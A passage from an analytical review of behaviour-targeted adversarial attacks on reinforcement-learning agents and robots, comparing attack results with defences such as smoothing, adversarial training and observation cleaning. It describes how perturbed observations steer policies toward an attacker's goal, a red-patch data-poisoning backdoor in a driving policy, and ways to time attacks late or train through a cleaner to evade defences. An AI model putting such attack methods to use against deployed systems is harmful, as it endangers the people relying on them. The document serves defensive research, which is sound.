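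On those two closing tasks, BIA with a small budget succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that the starting position determines the outcome. Some starting positions may require an action that the victim rarely takes and that a small alteration can't produce. If so, an attacker who can watch and wait for a favourable start could succeed with a budget that looks too small when results are averaged across episodes.

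### Running and walking robots

The other experiments on robots used MuJoCo's running and walking tasks, where the reward rises as the robot moves to the right. Bai and colleagues attacked two Decision Transformers, one controlling Cheetah, a runner with eight joints, and the other controlling Walker. Both robots are flat and two-legged. Under attack, Cheetah ran backwards and did a push-up with its body at 90 degrees, while Walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance with one leg raised.

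The evidence for these four behaviours consists of pictures and videos. Bai and colleagues report no success rates, no comparisons with another attack and no count of failed attempts. The pictures show that the attack can produce such behaviour at least once, and random noise seems unlikely to make a runner do a push-up. They can't show how long the robot kept it up. The project page lists a leg lift for Cheetah where the paper has the backward run, so the choice of examples was apparently flexible.

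Yamabe and colleagues report numerical results, but for an easier target. They deliberately trained their victims only to a moderate level, as a car's designer might limit its speed for safety. The attacker's goal was to make the robot move as fast as a fully trained one. The table shows the average reward for undefended victims at a budget of 0.3.

| Robot | Victim, no attack | Target policy | BIA | SA-RL | Targeted PGD |
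|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 3,027 | 4,574 | 4,423 | 4,681 | 3,975 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,178 | 3,688 | 3,602 | 4,023 | 2,823 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,405 | 3,513 | 3,198 | 3,056 | 1,673 |

BIA closed 85% to 94% of the gap between the victim's normal reward and the target policy's. An operator watching only the reward would have seen an improvement, as in the attacks on safe controllers that raised both reward and harm.

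SA-RL did better than both BIA and the target policy on Ant and HalfCheetah. Yamabe and colleagues explain that SA-RL can leave a robot alone when it is already moving well, whereas BIA keeps altering its observations to match the recorded style and may upset its balance. But BIA did better on Hopper, where this explanation should apply most because a one-legged robot loses its balance easily.

Targeted PGD did better than the researchers' dismissal of it suggests. It closed 61% of the gap on Ant and 43% on HalfCheetah, though only 13% on Hopper. Matching actions one step at a time may be good enough when the target is a faster version of what the victim already does. Targeted PGD was much less effective in Meta-World, where the target behaviour was usually quite different from the victim's own.

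### Camera images

The Meta-World and MuJoCo victims received lists of numbers such as positions and speeds, but many real robots rely on cameras. Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA with images in MiniGrid, a simple world in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal. The victims were again half-trained, and the attacker wanted them to reach the goal as well as a fully trained agent would. They observed either coordinates, with a budget of 0.3, or a colour picture of the grid, with a budget of three brightness steps out of 255.

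| Input | Grid | Victim, no attack | Target policy | BIA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 8 × 8 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Coordinates | 16 × 16 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Image | 8 × 8 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Image | 16 × 16 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

BIA closed about 96% of the gap between the victim and the target policy with coordinates, but less than 20% with images. On the larger grid, the gain from 0.38 to 0.48 could be due to chance, given how much the scores varied between episodes.

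However, the victims with image input were not robust. PA-AD, which had access to the victim's network, steered them almost perfectly within the same budget. The hard part is therefore finding the right alteration without that access, as it was for SA-RL in Pong.

Limiting the attacker's access thus protects a robot with cameras much better than one that reads a list of positions, at least against BIA and SA-RL. This protection may not last. Yamabe and colleagues leave targeted black-box attacks on vision as future work, and an attacker who can train a good stand-in for the victim may be able to use white-box methods on the stand-in. RAT, which uses the victim's network, might work better on images than BIA, but Bai and colleagues didn't test it on any.

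The experiments also took place entirely in simulation, where the readings were exact apart from the adversary's changes. A real arm has sensor noise and delays. Fan and colleagues drove a small wheeled robot off its track, which shows that attacks on observations can work on hardware, but their attacker wanted the robot to break a safety rule rather than follow a detailed target behaviour.

### Policies trained by imitation

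The arms in Meta-World learned by trial and error, but many robot policies learn by copying demonstrations. Vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, are also mostly trained this way. Bai and colleagues name targeted attacks on such models as an important direction for future work. Their Decision Transformer results are a small step toward this, since those victims also learned from recordings.

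The formulas behind RAT and BIA don't depend on how the victim was trained, but training may affect how the victim behaves in unfamiliar states. A policy trained only on good demonstrations tends to make larger and larger errors once it reaches states outside them. These errors help an attacker who wants any failure, but they may hinder one who wants a particular behaviour, because they make the victim harder to steer.

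An attacker can also tamper with the demonstrations a policy learns from. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, did this to a policy learning to drive in a simulated car-racing game. This poisoning attack breaks the assumption that the victim is already trained, but it does give the attacker control over a chosen action.

The policy sees 96 by 96 pixel images and has five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right and do nothing. Kalra and colleagues put a red 3 by 3 pixel patch in the corner of some images in which the expert was accelerating. They didn't change the recorded actions, so each poisoned example still looks like sensible driving. The policy learns to associate the patch with acceleration, and the attacker can then trigger acceleration by adding the patch to the camera image.

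Poisoning 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough for the patch to make the policy accelerate in 96% of cases, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. A less conspicuous patch of grey noise worked in 80% of cases. Without the patch, the poisoned policies drove about as well as the clean one, scoring 837 to 839 compared with 841, so an ordinary test drive would not have revealed the problem.

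Kalra and colleagues then used the patch to make the car crash. They limited the attack to 100 uses per episode and waited for moments when the policy was almost certain to choose one particular action other than accelerating, such as turning in a sharp bend. Lin and colleagues used a similar timing rule in Pong. With the red patch, the average score fell from 833 to −4,732, whereas using the patch at random moments only lowered it to 795. The standard error of the −4,732 average was 1,179 over 100 episodes, so a few episodes with extremely low scores probably account for much of the fall. With the grey patch, well-timed attacks reduced the average score from 858 to 577.

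In these tests, the attacker used control over one action for an untargeted aim, lowering the reward. To make the car follow a whole target policy, an attacker could try to plant five patches, one for each action, and show the patch for whichever action the target policy chose. This would be a poisoned version of CopyCAT, with patches in place of masks. Kalra and colleagues didn't test it, and the patches might interfere with one another. It would also have CopyCAT's limitation on a robot arm, whose movements are continuous.

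## Defences against behaviour-targeted attacks

A defender who knew that an attacker wanted a window-opening arm to close windows could train the arm to resist that behaviour. Normally the defender doesn't know the target, and the victim's own reward is a poor guide to it, because the target behaviour may lower that reward very little. Yamabe and colleagues write the defender's problem as choosing the policy π that minimises

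−J(π) + λ · [max_ν J_target(π∘ν) − J_target(π)]

Here J(π) is the victim's expected return on its own task. The bracketed term is the attacker's largest possible gain, as defined earlier, and λ sets how much weight the defender gives it. Most robust training methods try to limit this gain only for an attacker whose reward is the negative of the victim's. For any other attacker, the defender can't calculate the bracketed term because J_target is unknown. The defender can therefore either protect the victim's reward and hope that this also blocks attackers with other aims, or limit how much any attack can change the victim's behaviour.

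### Training that protects the victim's reward

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 along with SA-RL, is a form of adversarial training. It freezes the victim and trains an adversary to minimise the victim's reward, then freezes the adversary and trains the victim to earn reward despite it, repeating this cycle many times. PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD as the adversary. A window-opening arm trained this way learns to open windows under the alterations that best stop it from opening them. The adversary earns nothing extra for making the arm close the window, so the arm may never encounter the alterations that would make it close one.

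RAD, by Belaire and colleagues (2024), minimises regret, the amount by which an attack lowers the victim's return. WocaR, by Liang and colleagues (2022), instead maximises an estimate of the victim's worst return under attack, which it calculates without training an adversary. The two aims can favour different policies. Suppose one policy earns 100 normally and 70 under the worst attack, and another earns 65 in both cases. WocaR's aim favours the first policy because its worst return is higher, while RAD's favours the second because it has no regret.

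Both methods still measure harm by the victim's reward, so an attack like the earlier one on the recommender, which doesn't lower that reward, counts as harmless.

WocaR also smooths the policy, but mainly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the victim's reward. It could therefore leave the policy unsmoothed at a junction where two routes are equally fast but only one passes the attacker's shop.

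A defence by Xiangyu Liu and colleagues (2024) prepares several robust policies and chooses among them using the rewards from earlier episodes. It can adapt to more than one kind of attack, but an attack that leaves the reward unchanged gives it no signal to switch policies.

### Policy smoothing

SA-PPO (Zhang et al., 2020) adds a penalty to ordinary PPO training. For each state, the penalty is the largest KL divergence between the victim's action probabilities in the true state and in any altered state within a chosen range. The penalty doesn't depend on reward, so it works against every target behaviour at once.

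Searching the whole range for the worst altered state would be slow. The program therefore uses convex relaxation, which passes the range of possible readings through the network layer by layer and computes limits on the outputs. This gives an upper limit on the divergence, which may be well above the true maximum. The defender must also guess the attacker's budget, because the penalty covers only alterations within the chosen range.

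Smoothing can make the victim worse at its own task. If the range allows an attacker to shift a handle's reported position by 3 cm, the victim must learn to act almost the same when the handle has really moved 3 cm, which may not work for a task that requires precise movements.

### A limit on any attacker's gain

Yamabe and colleagues justify smoothing with Theorem 6.1 of their paper, which bounds the attacker's gain. In the derivation here, a return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the attacker's reward at each step lies between 0 and R_max.

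Let k_t be the average KL divergence at step t between the victim's normal policy and its perturbed policy:

k_t = average of D(π(· | s) ‖ (π∘ν)(· | s)) over the states visited at step t without an attack

Let P_t and Q_t be the distributions of states and actions at step t without and with the attack. Both runs start from the same states, and the environment responds in the same way to the same state and action. Only the victim's choices can add to the difference between them, so

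D(P_t ‖ Q_t) ≤ k₀ + k₁ + … + k_t

The next step combines all times. Let P and Q be the two occupancy measures, each multiplied by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1. The divergence between two averages is never more than the average of the divergences, which gives

D(P ‖ Q) ≤ (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ (k₀ + … + k_t) = Σₜ γᵗ k_t

The last equality holds because k_t contributes at step t and every later step, so its total weight is γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … = γᵗ/(1−γ), and the factor 1 − γ cancels the denominator. We call the resulting sum K.

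Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on probabilities: no event can differ in probability between P and Q by more than √(K/2). The attacker's discounted return therefore rises by at most

gain ≤ R_max/(1−γ) · √(K/2), where K = Σₜ γᵗ k_t

To compute the bound, the defender needs to know nothing about the target except the largest reward per step. The defender can estimate K by running the victim without an attack and finding the worst alteration in each state the victim visits.

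The printed theorem has a different constant. In the same notation it is

gain ≤ R_max · √(2K/(1−γ))

The paper defines returns as discounted sums, but its proof sometimes uses occupancy measures that add up to 1 and sometimes leaves out the factor 1 − γ. As a result, the printed bound can be too low for discounted sums. Suppose a robot's first action takes it into one of two corridors with equal probability. The attacker receives a reward of 10 at every step in the first corridor, for a discounted return of 1,000 with γ = 0.99, and nothing in the second. An attack that only changes the first action, raising the probability of the first corridor from 0.50 to 0.51, increases the attacker's expected return by 10. Here K is 0.0002, so the bound derived above is 1,000 × √0.0001 = 10, which equals the actual gain, while the printed formula gives 2.

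If the returns are instead multiplied by 1 − γ, the printed bound is valid but much looser than necessary. The error doesn't affect the main idea, that a less sensitive victim gives every attacker less to gain.

### How small the sensitivity must be

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 10 per step, no attacker can earn more than 1,000. The bound is therefore informative only if it is below 1,000, which requires K to be less than 2. If the divergence k is the same at every step, K = 100k, so k must be below 0.02.

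For a robot arm, k is half the square of the shift in the average movement, where the shift is measured in units of spread. The table shows what different shifts would mean.

| Shift at every step, in spreads | Divergence per step | Bound on the attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| 0.002 | 0.000002 | 10 |

The first row matches the largest alteration permitted in the earlier RAT example. The bound is then ten times the most the attacker could earn. To limit the gain to a tenth of that maximum, the defender would have to keep the shift within 2% of the spread at every step.

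Yamabe and colleagues don't report how large the divergences were in their trained victims. Unless the divergences were tiny, the theorem is a reason to try smoothing but guarantees nothing about the resulting policy. A victim can also lower its divergence without making its average movement any harder to steer, by acting more randomly so that the same shift in its average action is smaller relative to the spread of its actions.

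### Smoothing the early steps most

In the sum K, the divergence at step t has weight γᵗ, since an early deviation can affect everything that follows. Yamabe and colleagues put the same weight into the smoothing penalty and call the method Time-Discounted Robust Training (TDRT). It minimises

−J(π) + λ Σₜ γᵗ max_ν D(π(· | s_t) ‖ (π∘ν)(· | s_t))

With γ = 0.99, the penalty's weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.37 at step 100 and 0.05 at step 300. The victim should then have more freedom to make precise movements late in an episode. The step number affects only the weight and is not an input to the policy. (The paper's pseudocode adds the penalty to a quantity that the program maximises, which would reward sensitivity. This must be a misprint, because the stated objective has the opposite sign.)

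The derivation showing why early steps matter in behaviour-targeted attacks also holds when the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed and a constant added to make it positive. The importance of early steps is therefore not specific to behaviour-targeted attacks, though Yamabe and colleagues describe it as an insight unique to that setting.

The weighting assumes that the attacker discounts later rewards just as the defender does. Suppose an attacker wants a delivery robot to hit a particular door at step 300, which earns the attacker a single reward of 10. Discounted to the start, that reward is worth only 0.49 against a maximum of 1,000, so an attack that made the collision certain would look negligible even though it achieved everything the attacker wanted.

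For such an attacker, the relevant limit is the one on a single step. The probability of the collision can rise by at most √((k₀ + … + k₃₀₀)/2). This bound gives every step up to the collision equal weight, but TDRT penalises sensitivity at step 300 about a twentieth as much as at the start. An attacker could leave the observations unchanged until the robot was near the door and then begin the attack.

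This matters less when late states resemble early ones. A walking robot repeats nearly the same movements, and the policy doesn't take the step number as input, so smoothing the first strides also smooths later ones. A robot arm usually has to travel to the handle first, so its most important states come later and may get the weakest smoothing. Yamabe and colleagues did not test an attacker who waits for a late event.

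### Results on ten tasks

Yamabe and colleagues tested the defences on the ten Meta-World tasks they used for their own attack, with the same budget. They ran six attacks on each victim: random noise, targeted PGD, SA-RL, PA-AD and both versions of BIA. The table shows the highest average reward any of the six attacks achieved on the attacker's task, so lower figures are better for the defender.

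| Attacker's task | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,378 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 1,607 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| Close faucet | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
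| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,832 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 534 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 30 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 482 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 712 |

These are the maxima from the paper's full results. Its summary table has lower figures in a few places, including 4,270 for ATLA on closing the window. The largest discrepancy is for TDRT on pressing the handle, where the summary lists 1,928 but the full results list 4,067 under SA-RL. One of the two must be wrong. If the full results are right, TDRT gave little protection on this task.

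Adversarial training was unreliable. ATLA barely reduced the attacker's reward for closing the window, and on both faucet tasks it made the victim easier to redirect than it was with no defence. But it reduced the attacker's reward for pulling the handle from 4,268 to 534. Yamabe and colleagues state that adversarial training works only against the attack it anticipates. This describes most of the table well, but the handle result shows that it is too strong as a general rule.

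Smoothing worked much better. On nine tasks, the best attack on the SA-PPO victim earned less than half of what it earned without a defence. On the tenth, opening the faucet, it earned 58%. WocaR, which smooths only some states, usually fell between SA-PPO and the methods based on reward alone. This pattern suggests that the protection comes from the smoothing.

Closing the drawer is the clear exception. The victim had learned to open drawers, and attacks on the TDRT victim earned a reward of 4,860, slightly more than attacks on an undefended one. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced this only to 4,592. Attacks on the SA-PPO victim earned just 4, but its own reward for opening drawers fell from 4,714 to 2,156. The paper's claim that both smoothing methods are more robust "in all tasks" is therefore wrong.

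One possible explanation is the weakness against late attacks. An arm that opens drawers must first move its hand to the handle, and an attacker who wants the drawer shut can let it do so. The attack then only has to turn the pull into a push, by which time TDRT's penalty is already weaker. Pressing a handle instead of pulling it may work the same way. Yamabe and colleagues could test this by recording when the victim's actions first depart from normal in each episode.

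A low score in the table shows only that these six attacks failed. BIA did especially badly against smooth victims. On the window-closing task against SA-PPO, it scored 21, while SA-RL scored 485. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA's training may collapse when the victim can hardly imitate the target. PA-AD and targeted PGD also failed against most smooth victims despite having white-box access, which makes it less likely that the attacks failed for lack of information. But nobody has published a test of RAT against TDRT, and RAT did well on the opening tasks, where these attacks struggled even against undefended victims.

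### The cost to normal performance

Without an attack, TDRT earned more reward than SA-PPO on all ten tasks, by an average of 28.2%. Most of this average comes from two tasks, opening the drawer (96.5%) and locking the door (82.5%). The median gain is about 13%. Opening the drawer is also the victim's task in the drawer-closing test, where TDRT failed to stop the attack. Without the drawer-opening task, the average gain is 20.6%.

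Across the ten tasks, agents trained with SA-PPO earned 23% less normal reward than undefended agents, and those trained with TDRT earned 7% less. The loss varied by task: the TDRT victim that had learned to unlock doors earned 2,769, compared with 4,690 for the undefended one.

Part of TDRT's advantage could come from less smoothing overall. TDRT's weights average about 0.2 in a 500-step episode, so the same λ produces a much smaller total penalty than in SA-PPO. A defender could get a similar reduction by using SA-PPO with a lower λ. Yamabe and colleagues varied λ on four tasks, which makes a fairer comparison possible. Each row below uses the settings at which the two methods gave the most similar protection.

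| Attacker's task | SA-PPO: attack reward | SA-PPO: normal reward | TDRT: attack reward | TDRT: normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 485 | 4,367 | 482 | 4,412 |
| Open window | 253 | 4,219 | 253 | 4,403 |
| Open drawer | 405 | 3,984 | 413 | 4,839 |

TDRT keeps a higher normal reward in each case, though the difference is only 1% for the first task and 4% for the second. The early weighting therefore seems to have some benefit beyond weakening the penalty. The table leaves out closing the drawer because no setting of TDRT stopped the attack on that task. SA-PPO stopped it only at λ = 0.2 or more, where its normal reward was about 2,200 or less. The paper gives the spread between episodes but not between repeated training runs, so it's hard to know how reliable the smaller differences are.

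Training for the window-closing test took 3.8 hours with SA-PPO and 4.5 with TDRT, compared with 2.2 without a defence. ATLA took 7.8 hours because it trains an adversary as well as the victim.

### Running robots and camera images

When the attacker tried to make the moderately trained robots run faster, TDRT reduced the best attack's reward from 4,681 to 3,425 on Ant, from 4,023 to 2,606 on HalfCheetah and from 3,198 to 2,190 on Hopper. The attacks still closed 30% to 40% of the gap between the defended victim's normal reward and the target policy's. Running moderately faster evidently requires smaller changes in behaviour than opening a drawer instead of closing it, so smoothing is less effective against this attack.

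TDRT also helped against reward-minimising attacks on fully trained robots. With TDRT, Ant earned a reward of 3,206 under the best such attack, compared with 850 without a defence. SA-PPO did slightly better than TDRT under attack (3,318) but worse without an attack (4,268, compared with 4,612 for TDRT).

In the grid world with camera images, TDRT reduced PA-AD's score from 0.92 to 0.58 on the smaller grid and from 0.94 to 0.63 on the larger one. Both reduced scores are above the defended agents' normal scores, 0.43 and 0.44, so the attacker kept some control.

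### Training against RAT's own attack

Bai and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about adversarial training. Their method RAT-ATLA alternates between training the victim and training a RAT adversary. RAT-WocaR estimates and minimises the reward of RAT's intention policy, so, like WocaR, it avoids training an adversary. The paper describes each method in about a sentence and doesn't specify how RAT-WocaR estimates this reward.

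Bai and colleagues compared both methods with ATLA and PA-ATLA on four tasks, under attacks by RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL. The table gives the victim's reward averaged over the three attacks, so higher figures mean a better defence. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because four of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

| Task | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR | PA-ATLA | ATLA |
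|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 668 | 607 | 497 | 560 |
| Door Unlock | 615 | 559 | 392 | 385 |
| Faucet Open | 466 | 1,541 | 466 | 543 |
| Faucet Close | 947 | 2,052 | 579 | 825 |

RAT-WocaR did better than both older methods on all four tasks, and RAT-ATLA did better on three. But the figures measure how much of its own reward each victim kept under attack, not how often the attacker succeeded, so a victim that earns 600 might be doing the attacker's task or nothing useful. Most of these rewards are also low for Meta-World, where Yamabe and colleagues' undefended victims normally earned around 4,500. Bai and colleagues don't report how their defended victims performed without an attack, so the victims may already have been poor at their tasks.

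Bai and colleagues also conclude that RAT attacks robust victims more strongly than the other methods do, but it lowered the victim's reward the most in only 5 of the 16 combinations of task and defence. On Door Lock, it was the weakest of the three attacks against both new defences. That could mean that training against RAT worked, or that a successful RAT attack need not lower the victim's reward. Attack success rates would distinguish the two explanations.

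In their conference slides, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training ineffective against behaviour-targeted attacks. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding because the two groups tested different things. Yamabe and colleagues trained victims against adversaries that minimise reward, then measured how well other attacks produced a chosen behaviour. Bai and colleagues trained victims against an adversary with its own target and measured the victims' reward. Training against one kind of attack may well help against that kind without helping against others.

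A defender using RAT-ATLA still has to choose which target behaviours to train against. A robot arm trained to resist attacks that make it close windows may remain easy to steer into a corner. Training against many targets might give broader protection, but each new target needs its own preferences and adversary, and no published experiment shows how many would be enough. Smoothing doesn't require choosing targets, and it was also the more reliable defence when Fan and colleagues attacked hardened safe controllers.

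### Cleaning the observations

A defender can also leave the victim unchanged and try to remove the attacker's alterations before they reach it. Two methods from 2024, one by Xiaolin Sun and Zheng and the other by Yang and Xu, use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. The model cleans each observation before the victim acts on it. As Yamabe and colleagues point out, one trained model can serve many victims, but cleaning requires extra computation before every action.

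Cleaning observations is attractive here because it doesn't require knowledge of the target behaviour, but an altered observation can look ordinary. If drawer handles normally appear anywhere within a 20 cm range, a handle reported 3 cm from its true position looks like any other handle. A cleaner that also checks earlier observations could notice a handle that jumps back and forth, but might miss one that is 3 cm off throughout the episode.

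An attacker may also be able to train with the cleaner in place. With BIA, the attacker only needs to see how the victim behaves after each altered observation, so they could treat the cleaner and the victim together as a single victim. The cleaner might still make the attack harder by removing the most useful alterations. Yamabe and colleagues consider diffusion methods complementary to TDRT but didn't test the two together.

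Wu and colleagues include detection, a related approach, in their survey of defences. A detector only has to identify that something is wrong, without recovering the true reading. The system then needs a safe response, such as stopping the arm, and an attacker could exploit false alarms to keep the arm from working.

### What the certificates cover

A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within a stated budget. Yamabe and colleagues review several such methods, including CROP, by Fan Wu and colleagues (2022), and CAMP, by Wang and colleagues (2025). CAMP trains the victim to maximise the certified radius, which is the largest change to an observation that the guarantee covers. According to Yamabe and colleagues, these certificates guarantee a minimum for the victim's return, which limits an attacker only where the attacker's gains reduce the victim's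 reward.

Other certificates apply to individual decisions. Bai and colleagues mention methods by Fischer and colleagues (2019) and by Lütjens, Everett and How (2020) that calculate, at every step, a lower limit on Q, the estimated future reward of an action. A victim can use this limit to avoid an action that might turn out badly if the observation is false. But Q measures the victim's reward, so two actions with equal Q can have very different value to an attacker.

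A guarantee about the action itself would be stronger. If the victim provably took the same action for every observation within the budget, no attacker could influence it in that state, whatever their aim. If this held in every state the victim visited, the attack would have no effect. Requiring identical actions is unrealistic for a robot arm with continuous movements, so a certificate would instead have to bound how much the movement can change.

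TDRT has no certificate, and Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that it may be insufficient where a system must be highly reliable. Its training program already calculates part of what a certificate would need, because convex relaxation gives a guaranteed upper limit on the divergence in each state. A defender could average these limits over many recorded runs, allow for sampling error, and put the result into the corrected bound, which would limit the gain of any attacker with a bounded, discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, however, the bound would be informative only if the limit on the divergence were below about 0.02 per step, and covering a late event would still require the stricter calculation that gives every step equal weight.
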